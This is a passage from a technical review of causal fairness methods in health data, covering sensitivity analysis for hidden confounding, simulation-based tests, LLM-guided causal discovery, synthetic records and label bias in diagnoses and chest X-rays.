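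The Australian indirect effect of −2.7 percentage points is harder to attribute to a hidden cause. To produce the whole effect, a hidden cause of severity and death that added 10 points to the risk of death would have to be 27 points more common among majority patients than among minority patients of equal severity. Plečko and colleagues did not check how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change their results.

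### From a single figure to a range

Sensitivity analysis tests how far an unmeasured cause could change a result. A researcher assumes an unmeasured cause of a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger causes until the effect disappears. An expert then judges whether a cause that strong is plausible. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

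Kilbertus and colleagues applied this to counterfactual fairness, the criterion for individual predictions described earlier. One of their models predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. The model is fair with respect to race if the unrecorded influences on grades are unrelated to those on test scores. The researchers let these two sets of influences correlate, calculated what each student's record would then have been if their race were different, and measured how much the prediction changed.

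Unfairness jumped at small correlations and then grew slowly. The researchers suspect the initial jump comes from a flaw in the model's fit instead of from confounding. A second test used a survey of British health service staff, with race as the protected attribute and three job satisfaction scores as predictors of health. This test needed a computer search for the worst combination of correlations, because making every correlation as large as possible is not always the worst case. The results followed a similar pattern.

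In both tests, the supposedly fair model had a lower unfairness score than two ordinary models, even with strong confounding. This is only limited reassurance, because the scores measure different things. The fair model's score is how much a prediction changes when race changes, while the ordinary models' scores are how far their predictions are from the fair model's.

### Bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects

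*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends the approach to the standard fairness model. It allows for hidden causes that connect the protected attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the confounders. For each effect, the method gives the lowest and highest values that such causes could produce, instead of a single figure.

A sensitivity parameter, Γ, limits how closely a hidden cause can be associated with group membership. When Γ is 1, its minimum, there is no hidden confounding. When Γ is 2, knowing the hidden cause could at most double or halve the odds that a patient belongs to a given group. The mediator and the outcome each have their own Γ.

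The calculation has four steps:

1. Write each effect as a difference between death rates, at least one of them hypothetical. In the worked example, one of these was the 14.6% that minority patients would have had with the majority's risks and their own severity. It is a nested counterfactual, because it sets group to one value for the risk of death and to another for severity.
2. Split each nested counterfactual into quantities that change group only once, such as how common severe illness would be if everyone belonged to the minority. Some of the remaining terms come straight from the data.
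3. Find the lowest and highest value of each hypothetical quantity that Γ allows.
4. Combine these extremes into a lower and an upper bound on the effect.

To illustrate step 3, suppose that half the patients of a certain age belong to the minority, and that 40% of those minority patients are severely ill. Without hidden confounding, 40% of the majority patients would also have been severely ill had they belonged to the minority. If Γ is 2, a hidden cause could lower that share to 20% by halving it, or raise it to 70% by halving the share who are not severely ill from 60% to 30%. Averaged over both groups, between 30% and 55% of patients of that age would be severely ill if all of them belonged to the minority.

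If the final range for an effect excludes zero, no unmeasured cause of the permitted kind and strength can account for the whole effect. Schröder and colleagues prove that the bounds are as narrow as their assumptions allow.

They also use the bounds to train prediction models whose effects stay small even in the worst case. They tested this on artificial datasets of 20,000 records each. The table gives the average bounds over five training runs in one setting. It also gives the model's accuracy, measured as the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5.

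| Model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Fair if there are no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

The worst-case model loses only a little accuracy here, but in the next setting, with a higher "confounding level", it scored only 0.52, against 0.80 for both of the others. That score is close to guessing, so the model's fairness in that setting means little.

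The simulation is also a weak test of hidden confounding. The hidden variable has an average between 1 and 4, depending on the setting, but a standard deviation of at most 0.14, so it is nearly the same for everyone. Raising the confounding level raises the average without changing the spread. Because the variable varies so little, it cannot make one group differ much from the other, and it could shift the outcome by less than half a percentage point. The second model's direct effect of about 0.05 also varied widely between runs, so unstable training may explain it better than confounding does.

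### Prison sentences

Schröder and colleagues tested the method on real data from the US Survey of Prison Inmates. They predicted the prison sentences of drug offenders, with race (white or non-white) as the protected attribute and criminal history as the mediator. They treated citizenship and whether a relative had been in prison as hidden causes, and set Γ to 2. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. The worst-case model's mean squared error was 5.0, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model. Most of that increase comes from the fairness requirement, because raising Γ from 1 to 4 increased the error only slightly.

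The training aimed to push all three effects on the predictions to zero, which makes the average predictions for the two groups equal regardless of what caused the original gap. The similar predicted sentences are therefore not a finding about the courts. The study does not establish how much of the gap is due to race, or how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain it. It also covers only sentences of up to a year, so it excludes any disparity in longer ones.

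### Frailty is outside the bounds

The proofs require each hidden cause to affect either one mediator or the outcome, but not both. Frailty in the earlier example violates this requirement because it affects both severity and death. Frailty is unrelated to race, so an analyst could correctly set Γ to 1. The method would then return a single value of +1.0 for the direct effect, when the true value is zero. Setting Γ higher would produce a wider range, but the proofs would not guarantee that it contains the true value.

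This is a serious gap for health data, because severity scores always miss something that also affects survival. Research on how much disparity would remain if a mediator were equalised does address unmeasured causes. Park and colleagues consider how much the gap in heart health between Black women and White men would shrink if the two groups had the same education. Their method measures how much hidden causes of both education and health, such as discrimination or an unknown genetic factor, could distort the answer.

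*A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (Shen, Visoki and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much the rate of suicidal thoughts among gay, lesbian and bisexual American adolescents would fall if their parents were as supportive as those of heterosexual adolescents with similar backgrounds. The analysis covers 4,510 young people whose parents were clearly supportive or clearly not, and leaves out a larger number in between. The estimated reduction was small, and an unmeasured cause could easily change it. Earlier studies had linked parental support to lower suicide risk but mostly ignored unmeasured causes.

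Worst-case reasoning has also been applied to problems besides hidden causes. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examines how wrong outcomes and missing people affect group metrics such as equalized odds. For one model trained on the Adult income data, if 5% of outcomes were wrong and 5% of people were missing, the true violation of equalized odds could, in the worst case, be as large as the metric allows. The real errors might have a much smaller effect.

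### What if nobody knows how strong the hidden cause is?

A range based on Γ = 2 means little if the right value could be 1.2 or 5. The meaning of Γ also depends on the sensitivity model. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes a general framework that includes several common sensitivity models, each with its own way of measuring how far a hidden cause differs between groups, so a Γ of 2 in one model may not allow the same amount of confounding as a Γ of 2 in another.

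Schröder and colleagues reply that analysts can raise Γ until the range includes zero, and report that value. Park and colleagues similarly report a "robustness value", the strength of the weakest hidden cause that would change the conclusion, assuming it is related equally strongly to the mediator and the outcome. This is a good answer because analysts can calculate these values without guessing how strong the hidden cause actually is. Readers can then argue over whether a cause that strong exists.

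To have that argument, they need to know what the value means in practice. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) reports that some researchers think the parameter needs no real-world interpretation, because it is enough that the original model might be wrong for some reason. Others, including the economist James Heckman, want parameters they can interpret. For a dispute about bias, Heckman's view is more convincing, because a doctor can say whether an unrecorded condition that adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death might be 10 percentage points more common in one group, but probably has no opinion on whether Γ exceeds 1.3.

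Analysts often compare the hidden cause with a recorded one, for instance by assuming that it is no stronger than age. This works best when they have already recorded the most important causes. It offers little reassurance in intensive care, where recorded severity strongly predicts death. If the unrecorded part of severity had even a fraction of that influence, it could fully account for a direct effect of 1 point.

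Analysts should also keep increasing the assumed strength of confounding until the conclusion fails. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit that tests a finding of unfairness against confounding strengths from 0 to 1.5. At 1.5, the lower bound on the harm was still about 0.21, far above the permitted 0.05. The finding is robust within that range, but the audit doesn't show how strong confounding would have to be to overturn it.

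A breaking point applies only to the kinds of hidden cause that the method allows. Even if a direct effect survived up to Γ = 3 under the bounds of Schröder and colleagues, a modest amount of unrecorded frailty could still overturn it. Fawkes and colleagues warn that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions creates a false sense of security. They recommend running it first with as few assumptions as possible, then adding more one by one to see which ones determine the result.

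Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, instead train a neural network to infer the hidden cause from recorded variables that it influences. They mention socioeconomic status as a factor that is hard to observe directly. In hospital records, insurance type and address might together reveal much about poverty. The method works only if the recorded variables carry enough information. Severity scores may reveal little about whether a crisis was preventable, though a family doctor's record of missed appointments and unfilled prescriptions would reveal more.

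## Does the method recover the right answer in simulated data?

Researchers can't use real hospital records to check whether a causal decomposition is correct, because each patient belongs to one group and the records never show how the same patient would have fared in the other. Drug trials get around this problem by assigning treatments at random, but no trial can assign people a race or a sex. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that no real dataset can test a method that answers counterfactual questions, and argue that researchers therefore need data simulated from invented models.

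In a simulation, researchers know the true effects because they wrote the equations. In the worked example of an intensive care unit, the direct effect is +1.0 points by construction. If a computer draws 1,000 patients from that example, half from each group, and estimates the direct effect by counting, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so a single estimate could easily be −2 or +4. With a million patients, the standard error falls to about 0.08 points. Most tests of fairness methods are more elaborate simulations of this kind.

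### Simulated, semi-synthetic and copied records

In fully simulated data, the researcher invents every variable. Semi-synthetic data are partly based on real records. For example, a researcher might keep patients' actual ages and diagnoses but calculate their outcomes from an invented equation, or fit a causal model to real records and use it to generate artificial patients. The researcher knows the true effect only because they chose the equation or graph used to generate the data.

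The supposedly true answer in simulated data can itself be wrong, so a good method could fail the test. Poinsot and colleagues checked RealCause, a widely used program that fits a model to existing data and generates new datasets for testing causal methods. They ran it on a standard benchmark and compared the average effect in its output with the true one. In the setup RealCause's creators had used, the output was off by 0.17, against a true effect of 4.02. Over 20 random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. Over 100 versions of the benchmark, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45.

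Synthetic copies are new records that a program generates to resemble real ones, usually so that researchers can share or enlarge a dataset. The true effects in a copy are unknown. Researchers can compare the effects estimated from the copy with those estimated from the original, but if the causal graph is wrong, the estimates can match and still be wrong.

### Hundreds of mediators

Kashyap and colleagues simulated the standard fairness model before applying it to health records. They represented each arrow in the graph by a small neural network with random settings, which makes the relationships strongly non-linear. They first generated people with group drawn at random. They then generated outcomes with group set separately for the mediators and for the outcome, so that the two values could match or differ. These runs directly produce the hypothetical rates that an analyst of real records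 has to estimate, such as B and C in the worked example.

The simulations had between 750 and 1,750 mediators, to match the size of a coded medical history. The table gives the average error of doubly robust estimates, as a percentage of the true effect. "Top 20%" means the researchers kept only the most useful fifth of the mediators before making the estimates.

| Mediators | People | Direct, all mediators | Direct, top 20% | Indirect, all mediators | Indirect, top 20% |
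|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10,000 | 79% | 46% | 124% | 78% |
| 750 | 100,000 | 32% | 11% | 53% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 40% | 22% | 70% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 11% | 4% | 33% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 43% | 24% | 121% | 65% |
| 1,250 | 100,000 | 10% | 32% | 30% | 93% |
| 1,500 | 10,000 | 35% | 16% | 107% | 30% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 9% | 10% | 31% | 14% |
| 1,750 | 10,000 | 50% | 21% | 95% | 35% |
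| 1,750 | 100,000 | 26% | 7% | 51% | 12% |

If the true indirect effect were −4.0 points, an error of 124% would put the estimate at about −9 or +1, so the analyst might even get the sign wrong. Larger samples helped, but even with 100,000 people the estimated indirect effect was off by 30% to 53% when the researchers kept every mediator.

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that errors are large with 500 or more mediators, but their simulations can't establish that threshold because the smallest number they tried was 750. The errors also didn't grow steadily with the number of mediators. With 100,000 people, they were largest at 750 mediators. Without a run at 5 or 50 mediators, it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the number of mediators and how much from the particular random networks.

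The spurious effect was easier to estimate. Its average error was below 17% in 19 of the 20 combinations of mediators and sample size, and 42% in the other. Its formula doesn't contain the mediators, so discarding some of them didn't affect it.

To choose which mediators to keep, the researchers trained a model to predict the outcome, then shuffled one mediator's values at a time among people. They kept the 20% of mediators whose shuffling worsened the predictions most. This generally worked better than keeping the mediators that differed most between the two groups, or compressing all the mediators into a shorter list of numbers.

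With 1,250 mediators, however, the same step made the estimates worse in large samples. The error in the indirect effect was 94% with 50,000 people, 84% with 75,000 and 93% with 100,000, so more data did not fix it. This is probably because the discarded mediators carried much of the indirect effect, which was then counted as direct.

An analyst with real records can't tell whether discarding mediators helps or hurts. Kashyap and colleagues ran four studies of real patients and used the shuffling method in three, which had 768 mediators each. The fourth, on schizophrenia, had 1,570 mediators, and they selected them with a different technique that the simulations had not tested. This problem affects the intensive care analyses by Plečko and colleagues much less because they use only three or four mediators.

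### Can an algorithm find the graph?

Even the standard fairness model requires analysts to know which variables the protected attribute affects. Causal discovery algorithms try to learn from the data which variables affect which others. Some newer ones also query a language model, which can draw on what people have written about the variables.

In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) tested both approaches on a graph with 15 variables and 28 arrows. They took the variables from the Adult income dataset and added direct arrows from sex and race to income. Another 25 paths led to income indirectly, for example from sex through education and occupation. To make the task harder, they added random errors to the data and a hidden cause, representing social privilege, that affected education, capital gains and working hours.

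The data are called semi-synthetic, but only the variables' names and categories come from the real dataset. Every value comes from a hand-written equation, and some of the equations are extreme. In the version with the hidden cause, for example, only people of one sex and one race can have a high income.

The paper's own method ranks pairs of variables by a score that combines their statistical association, the language model's confidence in its earlier answers, and how rarely the program has asked about the pair. It then asks the language model whether the first variable causes the second, and adds an arrow unless that would create a loop. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of questioning a language model and four purely statistical algorithms. The figures are averages over four simulated datasets.

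| Method | Arrows drawn | Drawn arrows that are correct | True arrows found | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 28 | | | 2 | 25 | 4.27 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 79% | 46% | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Language model, variable by variable | 64 | 33% | 75% | 3 | 44 | 2.93 |
| Language model, pair by pair | 69 | 33% | 81% | 3 | 222 | 6.14 |
| GES | 44 | 37% | 58% | 0 | 45 | 2.89 |
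| PC | 33 | 35% | 42% | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| DAGMA | 50 | 14% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 4% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effects can't be percentage points, because income is either high or low and no probability can change by more than 1. They are useful only for comparison with the true value.

All four statistical algorithms missed both direct arrows, although the equation for income depends heavily on sex and race. The two simpler language model methods found both but also added a false direct arrow from age to income, which an auditor might have reported as age discrimination. Zanna and Sano's method avoided this mistake, but it found so few of the indirect paths that its total effect was 0.77 instead of 4.89, and an auditor who relied on it would have missed 84% of the bias.

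Even this result may overstate the method's accuracy. For each dataset, Zanna and Sano ran their method about 200 times with different settings and reported the run whose graph best matched the true graph. This selection is impossible with real records, because the true graph is unknown. They also based the true graph on earlier research about sex, race and income, which was probably in the language model's training data. The test therefore partly measures whether the language model's output matches that research, and a match would improve the score even if the research were wrong.

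The method was no better at finding arrows in two medical graphs. It found 48% of the arrows in a 20-variable graph of heart disease in newborns and under 8% in a 221-variable graph of nerve pain. Newer language models might draw better graphs, but when several graphs fit the data equally well, choosing the right one would still require information from outside the records.

### Removing an effect without a graph

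FairPFN is a neural network that avoids the search for a causal graph. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 1.5 million invented causal models. From each model, they generated a dataset in which a protected attribute influenced the outcome, then removed every arrow leaving that attribute and generated the outcome again. The network learned to predict this second, fair outcome from the biased dataset. To apply it to a new dataset, the user only has to identify the protected attribute.

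Robertson and colleagues tested the FairPFN network on 600 datasets, 100 from each of six hand-written causal models, each with 100 to 10,000 people. Because they knew the equations, they could change everyone's group and measure how much the predictions still changed. In 40% of the datasets, no competing method beat FairPFN on both fairness and accuracy, even though some competitors had access to the true causal model. Among four methods without that access, FairPFN's average rank for removing the effect of group was 1.88, where 1 is best.

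These tests concern fair prediction, which is a different task from measuring bias. FairPFN is designed to remove the total causal effect from its predictions, but it doesn't report how large the effect was or divide it into direct and indirect parts. It is also imprecise relative to the effects found in health data. The effect left in its predictions could be as large as 20 percentage points of predicted risk in either direction, with the largest values mostly in datasets of fewer than 250 people. The direct effects in the intensive care studies were 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points.

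The researchers also tested FairPFN on two real datasets, one on law students and the other the Adult income dataset, and report remaining effects below 0.01. To calculate those effects, they had to assume a causal graph and fit equations to it, so the test depends on the kind of graph that FairPFN is meant to make unnecessary.

### A copy of 299 heart failure records

In *FAIRCAUSESYN*, Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025) used a language model to write synthetic copies of 299 heart failure patients' records. They gave the model examples of real records, checked each synthetic batch for fairness and resemblance to the originals, and revised the prompts until the batch passed. In their analysis, sex is the protected attribute, age is the confounder and death is the outcome. The mediators include diabetes, smoking, blood pressure and several laboratory values.

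Nagesh and colleagues report an indirect effect of −0.047 in the real records and −0.0002 in the copy. Their formula subtracts the indirect and spurious effects, so the table reverses those two signs to let the three effects be added together. The figures are in percentage points. They don't state which sex they subtract from which.

| | Real records | Copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −4.77 | −4.29 | 0.48 |
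| Indirect effect | +4.72 | +0.02 | 4.70 |
| Spurious effect | −1.16 | −0.64 | 0.52 |
| Disparity | −1.21 | −4.92 | 3.71 |

In the real records, the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, which leaves a small disparity. The copy kept most of the direct effect but lost over 99% of the indirect effect, so almost nothing offsets the direct effect and the disparity is four times as large. The estimates of the indirect effect have standard deviations of about 0.7 points, far too small to explain a change of 4.7 points.

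Nagesh and colleagues nevertheless claim that the copy deviates from the real data by less than 10% on causal fairness metrics. The relative change is more than 10% in every row of the table, though only slightly more for the direct effect, the closest match. The claim is true only if "10%" means 10 percentage points, since no effect changed by more than 4.7 points. That standard is very weak. None of the original figures is larger than 4.8 points, so even a copy in which sex had no connection with anything would meet it.

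The claim that the synthetic data reduce bias by 70% has a similar weakness. The figure comes from comparing two prediction models trained to be fair, one on the real records and one on the synthetic data. The direct effect on predictions was 0.7 points for the model trained on real records and 0.2 for the other, so the 70% reduction is only half a point. The model trained on synthetic data also had a much smaller indirect effect, which is unsurprising because its training data had almost none.

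A copy of the data without bias may suit someone training a fair model, but a researcher studying bias needs a copy that preserves it. If a hospital shared this copy, anyone looking for the indirect effect would miss it.

The figures for the real records are also doubtful. One of the mediators is the length of follow-up, which Nagesh and colleagues list elsewhere as an outcome. Death ends a patient's follow-up, so an arrow should run from the outcome to this mediator, which the standard fairness model doesn't allow. Simulated data that matched the real records perfectly would have reproduced this mistake.

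### Simulations that assume the graph

The main objection to most of these tests is that they assume the causal graph is right when they ought to test it. Kashyap and colleagues generated data from the standard fairness model and then analysed it with the same model. This is a useful check of how accurately the estimator calculates the three effects when the graph is right, but it provides no evidence that the graph is right for a hospital.

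Suppose two analysts disagree about whether severity of illness is a mediator or a confounder. Each could build a simulation based on their own view and find that the method recovers the true effects almost perfectly, so the simulations can't settle the disagreement. A larger sample of real patients wouldn't settle it either, and would make the analyst who is mistaken more confident.

Poinsot and colleagues accept that researchers usually test causal methods on data that satisfy all the methods' assumptions. They add that researchers tend to design simulations in which their own method does well. In one case they cite, changing the outcome equation of a popular benchmark changed which methods looked best.

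They want researchers to simulate more carefully and to publish the kinds of causal model, question and data they used, the procedure that generated them, and how often it produced each kind of case. They also recommend starting with a simple model and adding one difficulty at a time, such as a hidden cause, selection bias or an incorrect graph, to see which one makes the method fail.

*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this. The user specifies a range of causal models, and the program draws models at random from that range, generates a dataset from each and calculates the true answers to a set of causal questions. The researchers compared four neural network methods on 2,500 questions per setting. DCM had the smallest average error when the equations in the simulated models were linear but the largest when they were neural networks. VACA was the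 most accurate when the equations were neural networks but failed to return an answer to 53% of the questions when they were linear.

A method's success in one family of simulations may therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform in another. This also applies to the error rates in the health records study, because Kashyap and colleagues used neural networks for every arrow.

### Tests with a wrong graph

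To test the causal assumptions, a researcher has to generate data from one model and analyse them as if they came from another. Robertson and colleagues did this with FairPFN, which assumes that nothing causes the protected attribute. When they simulated data in which the attribute did have causes, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary prediction model and stopped removing the attribute's effect. This is worrying for hospital data, where race is often linked to age and address for reasons outside the records.

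Poinsot and colleagues ran two such tests on CausalNF, a method for estimating counterfactuals that assumes smooth, reversible equations. In the first, they violated that assumption, and the errors barely changed. In the second, they used two causal models that produce identical data but different counterfactuals. CausalNF consistently reproduced the counterfactuals of the same model, so it made large errors whenever the other model was the true one. The pay example raised against counterfactual fairness has the same structure.

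None of the algorithms in Zanna and Sano's experiment recovered the correct graph. The total effects calculated from the wrong graphs ranged from 0 to 6.7, compared with a true value of 4.9. One of the closest estimates, 3.4, came from questioning a language model variable by variable, but two thirds of the arrows in the resulting graph were false. A plausible total effect is therefore weak evidence that the graph is correct.

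None of these tests deliberately misclassifies a variable when splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects. CausalProfiler can hide variables from a method or give it an incorrect graph, but it does not yet calculate these three effects. It calculates total causal effects for people with given characteristics, and these estimates also depend on how the analyst classifies the variables. When estimating such effects, two of the neural network methods had average errors between 0.19 and 0.52 even with the correct graph, on a scale where no effect can exceed 1. Both methods were designed for continuous data and the test used categorical data, so the doubly robust estimators in the health studies might do much better.

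A researcher could build a test for intensive care by simulating the earlier example of two communities with unequal access to family doctors. The researcher would vary the levels of access and the death rates, and run the standard decomposition on the admitted patients each time. This would show how unequal access must be to produce a false survival advantage of half a point or one point.

Even a thorough set of such tests would include only problems someone had thought of. Poinsot and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which they call "unknown unknowns", and suggest collecting more datasets that pair a randomised trial with ordinary records. For race and sex, the closest equivalent is an experiment that gives clinicians identical case notes and changes only the patient's group. Kashyap and colleagues cite one in which clinicians were less likely to diagnose lupus when the patient was a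 man. Such an experiment can check the sign of a direct effect on diagnosis, but not the indirect or spurious effects.

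## What if the diagnoses or labels are themselves wrong?

The analyses so far assume that the recorded outcome is correct. That is reasonable for deaths, which hospitals rarely misrecord, but riskier for diagnoses. A patient has a diagnosis on file only if a doctor looked for the disease and recognised it. The recorded answer that a prediction model learns to reproduce, such as "lupus" or "no lupus", is called a label. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the data have label bias.

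When diagnoses can be wrong, a causal graph needs separate variables for true disease and recorded diagnosis, where the standard fairness model has a single outcome. True disease, which nobody observes directly, has an arrow to recorded diagnosis. A patient's group may affect true disease, for instance through living conditions, and that path would exist even if every diagnosis were correct. Label bias is a separate path from group to recorded diagnosis that does not pass through true disease.

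Suppose damp housing causes a lung disease. Half of the minority and a quarter of the majority live in damp homes. In both groups, the risk of disease is 30% in a damp home and 10% in a dry one. Doctors diagnose 90% of cases in the majority but only 60% in the minority, and they never diagnose a healthy person with the disease. The disparity and effects below are the majority's rate minus the minority's, in percentage points.

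| | True disease | Recorded diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15% | 13.5% |
| Minority | 20% | 12% |
| Disparity | −5.0 | +1.5 |
| Direct effect | 0 | +6.0 |
| Indirect effect, through housing | −5.0 | −4.5 |

The minority has more disease but fewer diagnoses, so the missed cases reverse the disparity in the recorded rates. If doctors had found 67.5% of the minority's cases, those rates would have been equal.

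The direct effect of +6.0 is correct if the outcome is being diagnosed. If minority patients had the majority's chance of a diagnosis, another 6 in every 100 would be diagnosed. Reading +6.0 as an effect on disease is a mistake, and makes belonging to the minority seem to protect people's lungs.

Errors that are equally common in both groups distort the estimates less. If doctors missed a fifth of all cases regardless of group or housing, each estimated effect would shrink by a fifth and none would change sign.

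Mediators can be mislabelled too. If doctors overlook chronic illness more often in minority patients, those patients are sicker than their records suggest, and should die more often than majority patients with the same recorded health. Minority patients in intensive care survived more often than similar majority patients, and missed diagnoses of this kind would therefore hide part of that advantage rather than explain it.

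### Cost as a stand-in for need

A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is an American algorithm for choosing patients for extra care, which *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined. Michigan Public (2023) explains that the algorithm used healthcare spending to predict future health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care and often spent less, so they had to be much sicker than White patients before the algorithm recommended them.

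As a made-up example, suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 a year to a White patient's bills and $1,500 to a Black patient's, and the programme admits anyone expected to cost at least $10,000. A White patient then needs five illnesses to qualify, and a Black patient needs seven.

An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would find nothing wrong, because the predictions could be perfect for both groups. The bias lies on the causal path from race, through access to care, to spending, and it appears only when the predictions are compared with a separate measure of health. The designers could address it without correcting the records by predicting a different outcome, such as the number of chronic illnesses, although that count would miss any illness that doctors had not diagnosed.

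### Unequal testing

Many diagnoses depend on a laboratory test, and researchers who build prediction models often assume that untested patients would have had a normal result. If doctors test one group less often, more of its sick members enter the data as healthy.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Black and White patients received laboratory tests in the emergency departments of two hospitals, Michigan Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The American intensive care records discussed earlier come from Beth Israel Deaconess. The study paired visits by Black and White patients who had the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score from a triage nurse. The table gives the testing rate for White patients minus the rate for Black patients, in percentage points.

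| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin (heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

These gaps are smaller than the publicity suggested. The university's press release, *Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024), reports testing rates for White patients "up to 4.5% higher" than for comparable Black patients. None of the matched gaps that were significant at both hospitals is that large in percentage points, and for troponin the testing rate was higher for Black patients. Before matching, the gap for blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points, so differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency account for most of it.

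Nurses might also score the same symptoms as less urgent in Black patients, and matching on urgency would then hide some of the bias. Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the urgency score and got similar results. However, the pairs in the main analysis cover only 51% of Black patients' visits in Boston and 69% in Michigan. The study also cannot show whether doctors tested Black patients too little or White patients too much.

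A small gap in testing rates can matter when few patients are tested. In Boston, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, for 10.3% of the matched White patients and 9.5% of the Black patients. If infections were equally common in both groups, and as common among untested patients as among tested ones, the records would show about 8% fewer infections in Black patients. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because doctors tend to test the patients who look most ill, so the tests they skip would have found infections less often.

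*Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* compares patients who received the same diagnosis. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, Black patients had received less of the relevant testing than White patients, but there was no such gap among inpatients. Restricting the data to inpatients could still introduce bias through unequal admission, since doctors in the matched Boston visits admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients.

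The Michigan researchers also developed an algorithm that uses race and vital signs, such as blood pressure, to estimate which untested patients were probably ill. They tested it on simulated data in which they had relabelled some sick patients as untested and healthy. According to Smith, a model trained on the corrected data could tell patients with sepsis from those without about 60% of the time, roughly as well as one trained on unbiased data. A model trained on the uncorrected data did worse than chance. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had created the bias themselves and knew what form it took.

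### The chest X-ray dispute

Researchers have argued most about label bias in chest X-rays. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on 707,626 images from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health. Programs had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. An image counted as "no finding" if its report described none of the listed diseases as present.

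The study compares two kinds of error. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model marks as "no finding". The overdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with no recorded disease whom the model marks as diseased. In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

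The federal collection was an exception, where underdiagnosis was most common among men and people over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the collection had few images of people over 80 and came from a hospital that admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models were selectively marking underserved patients as healthy, and might be amplifying a bias that doctors already had. They argue that the models were not simply making more errors of every kind in these groups, because the groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis.

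Two critical replies appeared in 2022. The title of one, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, states its main point. The other, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, lists three ways in which the groups in these datasets might differ: in characteristics such as age, in how common disease is, and in how accurately they are labelled. The share of "no finding" images in CheXpert varies sharply with age:

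| Women in CheXpert | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

These figures could produce the pattern in the 2021 study without any mislabelling. Suppose an X-ray has an appearance that is twice as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. Among Black women over 40, 9% have no finding, so the chance that a woman with this X-ray is healthy is (2 × 9) / (2 × 9 + 91), or 17%. Among those under 40, 21% have no finding, and the chance is 35%. If the model labels everyone above 25% as "no finding", it will give the younger woman that label but not the older one, even though their X-rays are equally ambiguous.

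The model labels younger women with ambiguous images as healthy whether or not they are sick, which raises their underdiagnosis rate and lowers their overdiagnosis rate. The argument about opposite errors therefore rules out random noise, but not a difference in how common disease is between groups.

The explanation works only if a model can recognise age from an X-ray. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, showed that a model can, by training networks to tell patients aged 60 and over from younger ones. Given one random CheXpert patient from each group, the network scored the older patient as more likely to be 60 or over 92% of the time.

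Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both critiques, and their original paper had already addressed part of this one. The original paper argues that a model which misses more disease in one group harms that group, even if the reason is that the disease is rarer there. This is true, since a sick 30-year-old whom the model clears may wait longer for treatment whatever the reason. But by another measure in the same paper, the models favoured women and younger people, two of the groups they underdiagnosed, because they were more often right when they cleared these patients than when they cleared men or older people.

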